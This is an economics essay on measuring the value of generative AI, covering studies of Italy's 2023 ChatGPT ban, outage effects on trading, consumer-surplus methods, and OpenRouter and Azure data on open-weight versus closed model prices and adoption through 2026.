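The first result on Italy's 2023 ChatGPT ban also drew the most attention. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) studied more than 8,000 GitHub users and reported that Italian developers' output halved in the first two business days after the ban. That output was software releases by developers who listed an employer or other organization. Only about 2.4% of these developers publish a release on a given day. Broader measures of their activity showed no clear change, and releases soon recovered.

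A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced that paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). They compared more than 36,000 users over the four working days before and after the ban and found no overall effect on output. But Italian developers became about a third less likely to close an issue on a given day. Those with newer accounts became about 8% more likely to produce something. That result is borderline, and they think it may have occurred because these developers no longer lost time to ChatGPT's mistakes.

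*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana et al., 2025) followed 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before Italy's ChatGPT ban to four weeks after it. Losing ChatGPT reduced Italian developers' combined count of new repositories, commits and pull requests by 6.4%, and their use of new programming languages by 8.4%.

| Study | Developers | Period after the ban began | Effect on output |
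|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) | over 8,000 | 2 business days | releases halved, broader measures unchanged |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) | over 36,000 | 4 working days | none overall |
| Bonabi and colleagues | 88,022 | 8 weeks, including 4 after the ban | −6.4% |

The last estimate is the most useful because it covers the whole ban, but it is hard to convert into dollars. At the median American developer's pay, 6.4% of a month's work is worth about $715. However, commits aren't the same as finished software, and much of any loss falls on employers and users of the code.

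The ban also removed only one product. GitHub's Copilot still worked, though it ran on OpenAI's technology, and Kreitmeir and Raschky note that people could use other chatbots or get around the block with a virtual private network (VPN), which hides a user's location. Searches for VPNs jumped within days. The studies therefore measure the loss of ChatGPT after people had found substitutes, and that loss is much smaller than the loss of all AI would be.

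Share prices give a broader but less direct measure. WashU (2023) describes a study that compared the stock market values of Italian firms across industries during the ban and concluded that it had hurt their productivity. Investors may also have lowered their valuations of firms because they feared more regulation, and that fear would outlast the ban.

Outages of AI services provide a series of small experiments. Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market* reports that US share trading fell by roughly 10% during eight ChatGPT outages in 2023. The fall began about half an hour into the outages, which suggests that investors had been using ChatGPT to digest news rather than to place orders. Xiaoxue He's *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (2026) reports a 5.6% fall in trading by small investors. These are large effects for a product less than a year old, but eight outages is a small sample. Trading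 volume can also fall sharply during an outage without investors losing much, since someone who buys the same shares two hours later at nearly the same price loses almost nothing.

### What subscriptions reveal

A subscription shows only that the upgrade from the free version is worth at least its price to the buyer, but price changes reveal more. Suppose a lab cuts the price from $20 to $15 and its subscribers rise from 100 to 140. The original 100 save $5 each, or $500 in total. The 40 newcomers would not pay $20 but do pay $15, so each gains between nothing and $5. Consumer surplus therefore rises by $500–700 a month, and nobody had to answer a survey. Repeating this at many prices would trace out the demand for the upgrade. It would still say little about the free version, which is the one most people use. (Firms that pay by the token leave a fuller record of how they respond to prices.)

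People can value a service far more than they pay for it, as with video streaming. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the median American wanted $1,173 to go without video services for a year, while subscribers typically paid $120 to $240. The surplus was therefore five to ten times the payment, although the category includes YouTube, which most people watch for free.

Users can also give their attention in exchange for a service. New England Public Media (2026) reports that OpenAI has been testing advertisements on ChatGPT's free version and its Go plan. If a user puts up with the advertisements, that shows only that the service is worth more to her than the annoyance.

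Researchers can learn more by asking for bids. *PRISM-X* (2026), an experiment on personalized AI assistants, had people talk to four assistants and state the most they would pay for a week's subscription to each. The researchers then chose one assistant at random, and anyone who had bid at least its running cost could buy access at that cost. Under this rule, a person's best strategy is to bid exactly what the assistant is worth to them. Someone who values an assistant at £2 but bids £4 would have to pay £3 if that were the cost, and would lose £1. Bidding too low could mean missing a bargain.

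The bids measure what a new subscription adds for people who can already use free chatbots, so they should be far lower than the value of AI as a whole. The gap between a person's bids for two assistants also directly measures how much more she values one than the other.

Some demand may not show up in stated choices. Ash, Capozza and Galletta (2026), in *Demand for Conversational AI*, had 1,989 Americans choose between AI products that differed in purpose, price and other features. Help with administration or study attracted the most interest and romance the least. Making a product free raised interest sharply, but less so for friendship and romance. Participants also rated other people's interest in such products higher than their own. Ash and colleagues attribute that gap to embarrassment, and once they correct for it, the estimated consumer surplus from a free romantic companion changes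 from negative to positive. The correction works only if people judge others' interest accurately, and they may overestimate it.

### Asking a language model instead

Surveys are expensive and fewer people answer them each year, so some economists have tried using language models in place of respondents. In *LLM Time Machines*, Collis and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo descriptions of people who matched the participants in Facebook experiments from 2016 to 2024, and asked whether each person would accept money to give up Facebook. They report no significant difference between the model's median valuations and those of the real participants, who numbered about 1,500 a year.

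This evidence is weaker than it seems because the 2016 and 2017 results appeared in a journal in 2019, so the model may have been trained on them. The researchers also hope to estimate valuations for years in which nobody ran a survey, and there is no way to check those estimates.

*Augmenting Survey Data with Generative AI* (2026) found that models predict much better when they are given more than a person's age, income and similar traits. Training a model further on survey answers also helped, but accuracy varied between goods and between groups of people. The value of chatbots is probably hard to predict, since they change every few months and a model's training text is always somewhat out of date.

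### Adding free services to economic growth

GDP-B, the measure by Collis and colleagues that adds free goods to GDP, needs a price for each of them. It takes one from experiments like those on Facebook:

total income = (prices × quantities of paid goods) + (estimated values × quantities of free goods)

GDP-B growth is the inflation-adjusted growth rate of this total. For example, suppose an economy produces $1,000 of paid goods every year. In the second year a free chatbot appears, worth $10 to its users, and in the third its value rises to $12. GDP growth is zero in both years. GDP-B grows by 1% in the second year but only 0.2% in the third, because a free service adds to growth only when its value rises.

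Collis and colleagues calculate that Facebook added between 0.05 and 0.11 percentage points a year to American growth from 2004 to 2017. At the lower figure, annual growth rises from 1.83% to about 1.87%. Better smartphones, including their cameras, added about 0.63 points.

A rough calculation suggests that AI would add more to growth than Facebook. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's estimate of the surplus from AI rose by $67 billion in the year to July 2026. In an economy of about $30 trillion, that would add roughly 0.2 percentage points to growth. This figure has all the weaknesses of the survey it is based on, including the use of hypothetical offers.

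It would also count some gains twice. Suppose a freelance translator earns $50 more a month because a free chatbot lets her take on extra work. She would want at least $50 to give up the chatbot, so the survey includes that $50 in her surplus, but GDP already includes her extra earnings. This problem hardly arises with Facebook because few people use it to earn money, whereas nearly half of the AI users surveyed in 2026 used AI for work.

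### One chatbot or all of them

These methods give such different answers partly because some measure the loss of a single product and others measure the loss of every AI tool. A user might value her favourite chatbot at $100 a month, the next best at $95 and a third at $90, when all three are free and she needs only one. Losing her favourite would cost her $5 a month in value, because she could switch to the next best, but losing all three would cost her $100.

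| What disappears | What she uses instead | Her monthly loss |
|---|---|---|
| Her favourite | the next best | $5 |
| Her favourite and the next best | the third | $10 |
| All three | nothing | $100 |

Adding up the values of individual chatbots doesn't give the value of AI to this user. The losses from removing each chatbot separately add up to $5, because she would miss only one of them. The amounts each would be worth to her as her only chatbot add up to $285.

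Survey estimates of the value of AI tools can be inconsistent. In a preliminary result from late 2024 and early 2025, Collis and colleagues put the median value of ChatGPT alone at $25 a month, but their July 2025 survey found a median of about $3.40 for all AI tools together. One chatbot can't be worth more than the whole category, so unless valuations fell sharply within months, at least one of the medians is badly wrong. Such figures can vary widely with the sample and the wording of the questions.

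Facebook is a poor guide to how much a single AI company matters, because people use a social network to be where their friends are and can't move all their friends to another. In a Dutch laboratory, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the median student wanted €536 to give up WhatsApp for a month but only €0.18 to give up Skype. Both apps carry calls and messages, but the students organized their lives on WhatsApp and could easily replace Skype. Chatbots are closer to Skype, because a user can switch without persuading anyone else to switch.

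Many users already have an alternative. In the survey that Collis dates to the end of 2024, 84.5% of AI users had used ChatGPT and 51.1% had used Gemini, so at least a third had used both. Some users see differences between the products. New England Public Media interviewed Sarah Womer, who rotates her subscriptions among several AI companies and prefers OpenAI's for booking holidays. For someone like her, losing access to one company's service might cost more than $5 in the months when she needs what it does best. Saved conversations and personal settings also make it harder to switch services.

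The $5 in the example assumes that the other chatbots stay free. If the makers of the remaining two responded to losing their strongest rival by charging $10 a month, the user would lose $15. A lab can therefore be worth more to users than the value they get from its own product, because competition from it keeps other labs' prices down. This also benefits people who have never used its product.

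## Closed and open-weight models on OpenRouter and Azure in 2025

Firms that buy AI by the token leave records of which models they chose and their prices, so economists can study this market without asking buyers what AI is worth to them. Two late-2025 studies of such records both found that open-weight models cost roughly 85–90% less than closed models with similar test scores, yet buyers mostly chose the closed ones.

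*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) estimates that switching to better-scoring open models would have saved buyers $24.8 billion in 2025. The estimate relies on a doubtful figure for the size of the market and on the assumption that buyers care only about price and test scores.

The other study is *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, in which Demirer and colleagues describe how prices and market shares changed. (Mert Demirer also worked on the GitHub study of 100,000 developers, with a different team.)

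### The records

Both teams collected token counts and prices from the website of the aggregator OpenRouter. OpenRouter handled more than 100 trillion tokens in 2025, about as many as Microsoft's Azure cloud service handled in the second quarter alone. Nagle and Yue estimate OpenRouter's share of the market at roughly 1%. Its customers are mainly app developers, many of them at start-ups, and nearly half of their tokens go to programming.

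Demirer and colleagues also had records of individual firms' purchases on Azure from July 2023 to June 2025. Those firms are probably larger and more established, but OpenAI's models were the only widely used ones that Azure offered them. (One of the four economists works for Amazon and two for Microsoft, and both companies sell access to models. Nagle is chief economist of the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software.)

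OpenRouter's website shows list prices, which can differ from what customers pay, according to *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026). The biggest reason is caching. An agent sends the same long text to a model repeatedly, so the provider stores its work on that text and charges much less for each repeat. A physics paper, *Analytic next-to-leading-order helicity cross sections for vector-boson production at finite transverse momentum* (2026), reports that repeats made up 97% of the input tokens in one research project, which cut the cost at list prices from about $100,000 to about $18,000.

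### The fall in token prices

Demirer and colleagues grouped models by their scores on an index of eight tests and tracked the cheapest model in each group. The price of matching GPT-4, the best model of 2023, fell about 99.9% in two years, halving every two and a half months. By comparison, long-distance phone calls took 15 years to become 90% cheaper after the United States deregulated them.

The comparison with phone calls comes from the 2026 journal version of the study, which asator quotes at length in *LLMs werden radikal billiger*. The economists give three causes of the fall in prices. Developers learned to get the same capability from smaller models, which need less computation for each answer. Chips and the software that runs models became more efficient. Competition, including from open-weight models, forced sellers to pass on the savings.

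Other measures show slower declines. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) finds that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026, halving every 1.1 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones. An economy model from 2026 is much better than one from 2023, so the price of the tier falls more slowly than the price of a fixed level of capability.

The thousandfold figure may also be too high, because a small new model can match GPT-4's test scores without being as useful. Artzi, in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, calls public benchmarks a very poor measure of what models can do. (Artzi is a professor at Cornell and also works for Google DeepMind.)

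The prices most customers paid didn't fall nearly this much. During 2025 the average price on OpenRouter stayed close to $1 per million input tokens and between $2 and $4 per million output tokens. Buyers used most of the price decline to move to better models, much as people do with phones and laptops. The index score of the model serving the median token rose from 0.30 to 0.44.

Few customers bought the best models. In December 2025 the top model scored above 0.7, but 90% of tokens went through models that scored about 0.6 or less. On average, programmers used the most capable models and translators used the least capable. Customers working on search engine optimization paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens, while those doing legal work paid $0.16.

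### The price gap between open and closed models

To compare open and closed models of similar quality, Demirer and colleagues ran a regression on the input prices of 152 models. Their fullest comparisons hold constant a model's test scores, its age, its developer and how much text it can take in at once. In one of these, the logarithm of the price is 2.00 lower for open models:

1 − e^(−2.00) = 0.865

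Open models were therefore about 87% cheaper, which the economists round to 90%. With other sets of controls, the gap ranges from 85% to 91%.

Nagle and Yue calculated a simpler average price, weighted by use, for the summer of 2025. Closed models cost $1.86 per million tokens and open ones $0.23, about an eighth as much. The researchers attribute most of the gap to competition. Sixteen companies hosted the open model DeepSeek-V3, while only OpenAI and Microsoft sold GPT-5. Open models with more hosts tended to be cheaper, though the correlation was weak (−0.23).

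Direct evidence indicates that hosts of open models charge close to their costs. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) estimates that hosts of Meta's Llama 3 charged less than twice what they would have paid to rent the chips. Closed models' prices changed much less often than open models' prices. In a given week, the price changed for 0.9% of closed models' tokens, compared with 10.5% of open models' tokens.

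Open models weren't always cheaper than closed ones. In June 2025 the host Fireworks charged $3 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens for DeepSeek R1, according to *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025). OpenAI charged $2 and $8 for o3, a closed reasoning model. Nagle and Yue use each model's lowest host price and report that the median price gives similar results. But the cheapest host may run a worse version of the model, as He and colleagues found.

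### Market shares and catch-up time

Nagle and Yue found that closed models accounted for about 80% of OpenRouter's tokens and about 96% of spending between May and September 2025. In one week of September, customers spent $2.7 million on Anthropic's models and $76,000 on those of DeepSeek, the highest-earning open-weight developer.

Demirer and colleagues also say that the open share stayed below 30%, but their chart shows it rising from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then falling back to 25% by December. The decline followed the release of Grok Code Fast 1, a cheap closed model from Elon Musk's company xAI that some coding apps offered for free. The two studies' results for OpenRouter that summer therefore conflict, possibly because the studies treat free versions of models differently. Open-weight models have since reached 69.1% of OpenRouter's tokens, according to Tunguz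 in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*.

Better technology explains some of the closed models' lead in 2025, but open models soon matched their performance. For each week, Nagle and Yue took the closed model with the best score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, and counted the weeks until an open model matched that score. The average fell from 27 weeks in the first half of 2024 to 17 in the second half and 13 in the first half of 2025.

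The 13-week figure is the average time left until an open model catches up, which is shorter than the full delay after a closed release. Suppose a closed model comes out in January and an open model matches it 26 weeks later. The remaining wait falls from 26 weeks to one over that period, so it averages about 13. The typical delay after a release was therefore somewhere between 13 and 26 weeks. Eastwood's article on the study, *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, mistakenly gives the delay as 13 weeks.

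### How buyers respond to prices

The price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1%. A price cut raises total spending if the elasticity is above one, because token purchases grow proportionally more than the price falls, and lowers total spending if it is below one.

Comparing use of expensive and cheap models understates how much customers respond to price, because better models cost more and also attract more customers. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, makes this comparison and finds that a 10% lower price goes with only 0.5–0.7% more use. This implies an elasticity of less than 0.1, but the low figure mostly reflects customers' preference for better models.

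Demirer and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing hosts of the same open model. Suppose hosts A and B both charge 50 cents for a model on Monday, and A cuts its price to 40 cents on Tuesday. The model is the same at both, so if A's tokens grow relative to B's, the price is the likely reason. From 32,539 daily observations of this kind, the economists estimate an elasticity of 1.11.

The elasticity of 1.11 measures how readily customers move between hosts, not how much more AI they buy when AI gets cheaper. If a host that serves 100 million tokens a day raises its price by 10%, it loses about 10 million of them. If all that usage moves to other hosts of the same model, the host's elasticity is about one but the market's is zero. The economists expect the short-run elasticity for the whole market to be substantially lower than 1.11.

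The estimate is uncertain even as a measure of switching between hosts, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7 to 1.5. OpenRouter's software, rather than the customer, also makes some of the switches, because it sends requests to cheaper hosts unless the customer picks one.

The figure also looks too low to describe what happens over months. A seller facing an elasticity of 1.11 would earn most by charging about ten times its cost:

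best price ÷ cost = 1.11 ÷ (1.11 − 1) ≈ 10

Companies that hosted Llama models charged less than twice their chip costs, so they probably expected to lose many customers if they raised prices.

A later price cut on closed models gives another estimate of how use responds to price. From late July to mid-August 2026, OpenAI discounted two models, Terra and Luna, through OpenRouter. For most of that time, Terra was 60% cheaper than before and Luna was 90% cheaper. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that daily use rose 5.6-fold for Terra and 13.8-fold for Luna, while use of a third OpenAI model without a discount rose only 11%.

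| Prices compared | Elasticity |
|---|---|
| Different models (*State of AI*) | 0.05–0.07 |
| Hosts of all open models, ignoring which model they run | 0.55 |
| Hosts of the same open model | 1.08 |
| Changes in one host's price relative to other hosts of the same model | 1.11 |
| Terra before and during the discount | about 1.9 |
| Luna before and during the discount | about 1.1 |

The last two rows are rough calculations from the published increases. They imply that customers spent more on both models, but much of the extra money may have come from other models. The share of OpenRouter's tokens going to OpenAI's rivals fell by 5.3 percentage points during the discount, about three-quarters of the share that Terra and Luna gained. The rivals' token counts still rose slightly, so some of the extra use was probably new.

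None of these estimates covers the long run. A firm may need a year to find new uses for cheap tokens, build the software and train its staff, and daily data can't capture that.

### Replacing "dominated" closed models

Nagle and Yue call a closed model dominated if an open model was cheaper and scored higher in the same week. For example, the open model Qwen 235B scored 0.75 on GPQA, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 0.67. Qwen also did better on LiveCodeBench, a test of contest programming problems. A billion input tokens cost $2,000 with GPT-4.1 and $180 with Qwen, yet customers used GPT-4.1 far more.

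By this definition, open models dominated about 92% of the closed models on OpenRouter in the summer of 2025. The dominated models handled 79% of the closed models' tokens. Nagle and Yue then calculated what would have happened if every customer of a dominated model had switched to an open model that dominated it. Where several open models qualified, they tried three rules for choosing one: the best performance, the lowest price, or the best ratio of performance to price. On average, the price paid would have fallen from $1.72 to $0.50 per million tokens, or about 71%, and test scores would have risen by 14%.

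"Dominated" is a weaker condition than it sounds, because Nagle and Yue ran the calculation for one test at a time. An open model that beat a closed one at science questions could replace it even if it was worse at programming. The 14% improvement also varies by test. With the best-performer rule, scores rose by 51% on LiveCodeBench but by only 5% on a test of general knowledge.

Users could have made some of this saving without open models. Nagle and Yue note that customers of an old closed model could often have moved to a newer closed model that was better and cheaper. If a firm could cut its bill from $2,000 to $300 with a new closed model and to $180 with an open one, only $120 of the $1,820 saving depends on the open model.

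### From OpenRouter to the whole market

Customers spent about $49 million on OpenRouter in the 14 weeks Nagle and Yue studied, which comes to $182 million over a year. Their low and high estimates of the share customers could save are 57.4% and 80.0%:

$182 million × 0.574 = $104 million

$182 million × 0.800 = $146 million

To get from there to the whole market, they needed to know how much businesses spent on model access in 2025. They used a survey of 150 companies by the investment firm Menlo Ventures, which they read as showing spending of $3.5 billion in 2024 and $8.4 billion in the first half of 2025. They assumed exponential growth, which puts the second half at $26.7 billion and the year at $35.1 billion. Applying the median saving gives the headline figure:

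$35.1 billion × 0.706 = $24.8 billion

More than three-quarters of that market estimate is a forecast for the second half of the year. In an appendix, Nagle and Yue fit two other growth curves to the same figures and get much smaller estimates.

The starting figure may have a bigger problem, because Demirer and colleagues cite the same survey but describe the $8.4 billion as the level spending had reached by mid-2025, up from $3.5 billion at the start of the year. If those are annual rates, businesses spent only about $3 billion in the first six months. The table shows what each reading implies. The last row and the savings in the middle two rows are calculated here from the published numbers.

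| Meaning of the $8.4 billion | Assumed growth | Market in 2025 | Saving at 70.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending in the first half of 2025 | exponential | $35.1 billion | $24.8 billion |
| Spending in the first half of 2025 | power curve | $24.9 billion | $17.6 billion |
| Spending in the first half of 2025 | straight line | $21.2 billion | $15.0 billion |
| Annual rate in mid-2025 | exponential | $9.5 billion | $6.7 billion |

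Nagle and Yue also estimated the market in two other ways and got larger figures, $42.7 billion from Google's token counts and $60.4 billion from OpenAI's revenue. The second is hard to believe because it would give OpenAI, one of the best-known sellers, less than 4% of the market, based on API revenue of roughly $2 billion a year. The method works only if OpenRouter handles the same share of OpenAI's sales as of other companies' sales, but most of OpenAI's customers probably buy directly from OpenAI.

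The 70.6% saving may not apply outside OpenRouter either. OpenRouter attracts people who like to try different models, so other businesses may rely even more on closed models and have more to save by switching. But a bank or hospital that buys directly from a lab may also have better reasons to stay with it.

### Savings and surplus

Nagle and Yue assume that buyers would use the same number of tokens after switching, so a 70% price cut would save them 70% of what they used to spend. This calculation leaves out the value of anything they would do with AI only at the lower price, such as checking every invoice instead of one in ten.

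Suppose instead that the elasticity is one, so that buyers always spend the same total and use more tokens as the price falls. Imagine the price falling in steps of 1%. Each step is worth about 1% of spending to buyers, and since spending never changes, every step is worth the same amount. It takes about 120 such steps to cut a price by 70%, so the gain in consumer surplus is about 1.2 times the original spending. The exact formula is:

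gain in surplus ÷ original spending = ln(1/0.3) ≈ 1.20

| Elasticity | Tokens used after a 70% price cut | Spending after the cut | Gain in surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 times as many | 0.30 of the original | 0.70 of the original spending |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 3.3 times | 1.00 | 1.20 |

Buyers gain most in the last row, but their bills don't fall because they take the whole benefit as extra use. With Nagle and Yue's market of $35.1 billion, the gain would be about $42 billion instead of $25 billion. An elasticity of one is probably too high for the whole market in the short run, so the true multiple for an immediate price cut is more likely to be between 0.7 and 1.2.

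Both measures describe a lower price for the same product, so they apply to a switch from a closed model to an open one only if buyers consider the two equally good.

### Why buyers stay with closed models

Two hospitals might each pay $1.86 per million tokens for a closed model when an open one costs $0.23. The first knows about the open model but stays with the closed one because the lab accepts legal responsibility if something goes wrong. The closed model must be worth at least $1.63 more per million tokens to that hospital, which would be worse off if it switched. The second stays because its managers wrongly think an open model would make patients' data public, so it would save money by switching. The $24.8 billion figure includes the price difference as a saving for both hospitals.

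Nagle and Yue present the $25 billion figure as a measure of how much unobserved reasons matter and don't claim that buyers are irrational. They list about ten possible reasons, including safety and style that tests don't measure, the work of rewriting instructions for a new model, and managers' feeling that they won't be fired for choosing a famous supplier. Nagle told Eastwood that the figure doesn't subtract the cost of switching, which varies a lot between users.

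Small differences in quality can easily outweigh the price gap. A firm that uses a billion tokens a month saves $1,630 by switching to an open model at these average prices. At the median developer wage, 25 extra hours of work a month across all the firm's programmers, for example to fix the model's mistakes, would cancel that saving. Programming is the largest use on OpenRouter, but the study's tests are a poor measure of how well models do it. LiveCodeBench consists of short contest problems, whereas a coding agent has to change many files in a large existing program without breaking it.

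The quality gap between closed and open models may be wider in fields with little public data. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* predicts large differences in areas such as law and healthcare, because developers can't learn to do that work from text on the public web.

Habit is a less convincing explanation for why OpenRouter's customers choose closed models. According to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), they can change models by editing a single string, and they often do. The ten most popular models in December 2025 accounted for about 60% of tokens, and none of them had existed in February. Customers who change models several times a year have plenty of chances to pick an open one.

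But customers may find it easier to switch between models in the same family. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, and use of other companies' models barely changed. Instructions written for one Claude model probably work well with the next. Customers may also have liked something about Claude that the tests don't capture.

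Firms on Azure changed less. In mid-2025, slightly more than half used only one model in a given month, down from over three-quarters two years earlier. Most firms with at least two models did more than 90% of their work with one. Demirer and colleagues think these firms were mainly experimenting with the others.

More recent data suggest that many businesses are willing to use more than one supplier. Ramp's *Summer 2026 Business Spending Report* uses transactions from more than 70,000 businesses and finds that 52% of those that pay OpenAI or Anthropic now pay both. Both labs are closed, so the figure doesn't show whether the same businesses would trust an open model from a company they had never heard of.

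The evidence suggests that buyers of closed models got something they wanted for a good part of the extra price they paid, but nobody has measured how large that part is. A useful experiment would be to give firms free help switching to an open model and count how many went back to the closed one after a few months.

### The value of existing open-model use

Nagle and Yue also calculated what would happen in the other direction, if every user of an open model switched to the cheapest closed model that scored at least as well. Total spending would have risen by only 1.0–3.5%, or $350 million to $1.23 billion across their $35.1 billion market. That increase is at most a twentieth of the $24.8 billion.

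Open models had a small share of use in 2025, which explains part of the difference. Labs also sold small closed models that were already cheap, such as Google's Gemini Flash Lite. Small closed models have since become cheaper. Willison (2026) reports that OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% in July 2026, and that by that autumn Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna both cost 10 cents per million input tokens. That is less than half of the average open-model price in the summer of 2025.

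The calculation leaves out people who run open models on their own computers, because OpenRouter has no record of them. More importantly, it assumes that closed models would cost the same if open ones didn't exist. Closed models accounted for about 96% of spending, or $33.6 billion of the estimated market. If the labs could have charged 5% more without open rivals, their customers would have paid an extra $1.7 billion, which is more than the top of Nagle and Yue's range.

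Neither study measures how much open models hold down closed models' prices, and the cause of a single price cut is hard to identify. The trade site Forkast attributes Luna's 80% cut to competition from cheap Chinese models, while OpenAI attributes it to efficiency improvements, some of which its own AI found. Both explanations could be true, since lower costs would allow OpenAI to cut the price and competition would give it a reason to do so.

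## Chinese and other open-weight models in 2026

Buyers on OpenRouter mostly chose closed American models in 2025, but in the week to 22 November 2026, Chinese models processed at least 111 trillion of the platform's 210 trillion tokens, or 53%. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress, reports that most Chinese labs publish their models' weights.

Sacra's *Chinese models drive OpenRouter growth* estimates that Chinese labs had about 2% of OpenRouter's tokens in mid-2025. Among American companies, Chinese models' share was 4.5% in the first half of 2025, according to OpenRouter data reported by 许 in *便宜又能打！美国企业越来越爱用中国AI*. That share stayed above 30% every week from 8 February 2026 into the summer and peaked at 46%.

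The table continues the count for all customers. The September figures come from Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026), the October figures from Chu's *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (2026), and the November figures from Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026).

| Week in 2026 | All tokens | Chinese models | American models |
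|---|---|---|---|
| 7–13 September | 127 trillion | 61 trillion (48%) | 22 trillion (17%) |
| 5–11 October | 172 trillion | 87 trillion (50%) | 19 trillion (11%) |
| 16–22 November | 210 trillion | 111 trillion (53%) | 19 trillion (9%) |

The November counts cover only the nine most-used models, so both countries' true shares are higher. American labs lost share while OpenRouter was growing very fast. In the same week of 2025, the platform handled 7.18 trillion tokens in total, less than half of what three American models processed in November 2026.

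### Shares of spending

Chinese models' share of spending is much smaller than their share of tokens. In September, about 90% of the tokens processed by DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash were cache reads (repeats of text that the host had already processed), which cost about 0.6 cents per million. The model processed 41 trillion tokens in the October week. If the September proportion and price still applied, the repeats cost customers:

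0.9 × 41 trillion tokens × $0.006 per million = $221,000

That is more than a fifth of OpenRouter's tokens for the week, and it cost customers about as much as a small flat. By contrast, customers spent about $25 million a month on Claude Opus 4.6, more than on any other model, though it ranked only about fourth by tokens in April, according to Codesota's *OpenRouter trends* (2026).

Vercel, an American company that hosts web applications, runs a similar service and publishes shares of both tokens and spending. The first three rows below come from Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) and *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls*, and the last row comes from Vaughan-Nichols's *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (2026). The price ratio in the last column is each group's share of spending divided by its share of tokens.

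| Month in 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending | Average closed price ÷ average open price |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | under 4% | more than 3 |
| June | 29% | under 4% | more than 9 |
| July | 36% | nearly 9% | about 6 |
| August | 56% | 14% | about 8 |

heise online (2026) reports that the open-weight share of tokens had passed 70% by October. In July, most of the token share that Google lost went to DeepSeek, mainly in consumer products such as personal assistants. Anthropic still processed more tokens than any other developer. At least that month, therefore, open models were replacing cheap closed models more than the expensive ones that bring in most of the money.

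Total spending on OpenRouter has also grown, but far more slowly than use. Between the weeks of 5 January and 16 November, paid tokens rose 44-fold and spending 7.6-fold, so the average price per token fell by 83%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026). In the last four weeks of that period, tokens rose by 39% and spending hardly changed.

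OpenRouter calculates a price elasticity from these figures, which fell from 5.5 in the second quarter to 1.2 in the fourth. But this measure attributes all growth in tokens to lower prices, even growth from customers who joined because a colleague recommended the site, so it can't replace the estimates from hosts of the same model.

### Why OpenRouter is a poor guide to the whole market

Federal Reserve economists Carollo and colleagues judge that few Americans use open models. They cite a March 2026 poll by the research group Epoch in which fewer than 6% of consumers who use AI used open models. In Ramp's data on business spending, fewer than 6% of firms used the platforms associated with open models.

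Spending through OpenRouter is also small. Asplund's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* estimates that the company's revenue was running at $140 million a year in July. If OpenRouter keeps about 5% of what its customers spend, they were spending $2.8 billion a year. Anthropic alone took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Free offers also distort the token counts. Dataconomy reports that giveaways, including one by the coding tool Cline, raised the count for the Chinese model MiniMax M2.5.

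However, the polling and payment data can miss a lot of use. A traveller who chats with Airbnb's assistant has no reason to know that a Chinese model writes some of the answers. A firm that runs a downloaded model on servers it already rents makes no payment that Ramp could link to open models. Ramp's figure also counts firms, so a company that processes a billion tokens a day counts the same as one that processes a thousand.

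Carollo and colleagues suggest that OpenRouter and Vercel, whose customers use AI heavily, may give an early signal of wider adoption. Later figures from Databricks, which sells data software to large companies, support this suggestion. Blake (2026) reports in *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* that the open-weight share of tokens rose from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in November across thousands of enterprises that send AI requests through Databricks' gateway. These companies have also chosen a tool for switching between models, so the share among all businesses is probably lower.

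### Lindy's switch from Claude to DeepSeek

Lindy, a San Francisco start-up with about 25 employees, sells an AI assistant that writes emails and manages calendars. In NPR's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026), its chief executive, Flo Crivello, says the company was paying Anthropic more than it paid its own staff. In June 2026 he announced a move to DeepSeek V4, which he says was ten times cheaper and saved the company millions of dollars.

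A rough calculation makes that plausible. If an employee costs $15,000 a month, payroll for 25 people is $375,000. Cutting an AI bill of that size by 90% would save about $338,000 a month, or about $2 million in six months.

*Migrating from Claude to DeepSeek*, by Lindy engineer Škvorc, describes how the company switched. The team replayed real tasks through several Chinese models and found that the same model could score differently depending on its host, perhaps because some hosts ran compressed versions. DeepSeek V4 Flash did best, and the team rewrote their instructions until the model roughly matched the old ones.

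They then gave the new model to a few users, including their own staff, and added more over several weeks while watching whether people kept using the product. An earlier candidate, Kimi K2.5, had passed the replayed tasks but failed at this stage, where one user felt as if the assistant had had brain surgery overnight.

Crivello says Lindy moved all its traffic, but Škvorc says it moved most and still uses Claude when a user selects it or a task needs a stronger model. The 90% saving applies only to the traffic that moved. Both accounts come from the company, and firms that tried a cheap model and switched back have less reason to write about it.

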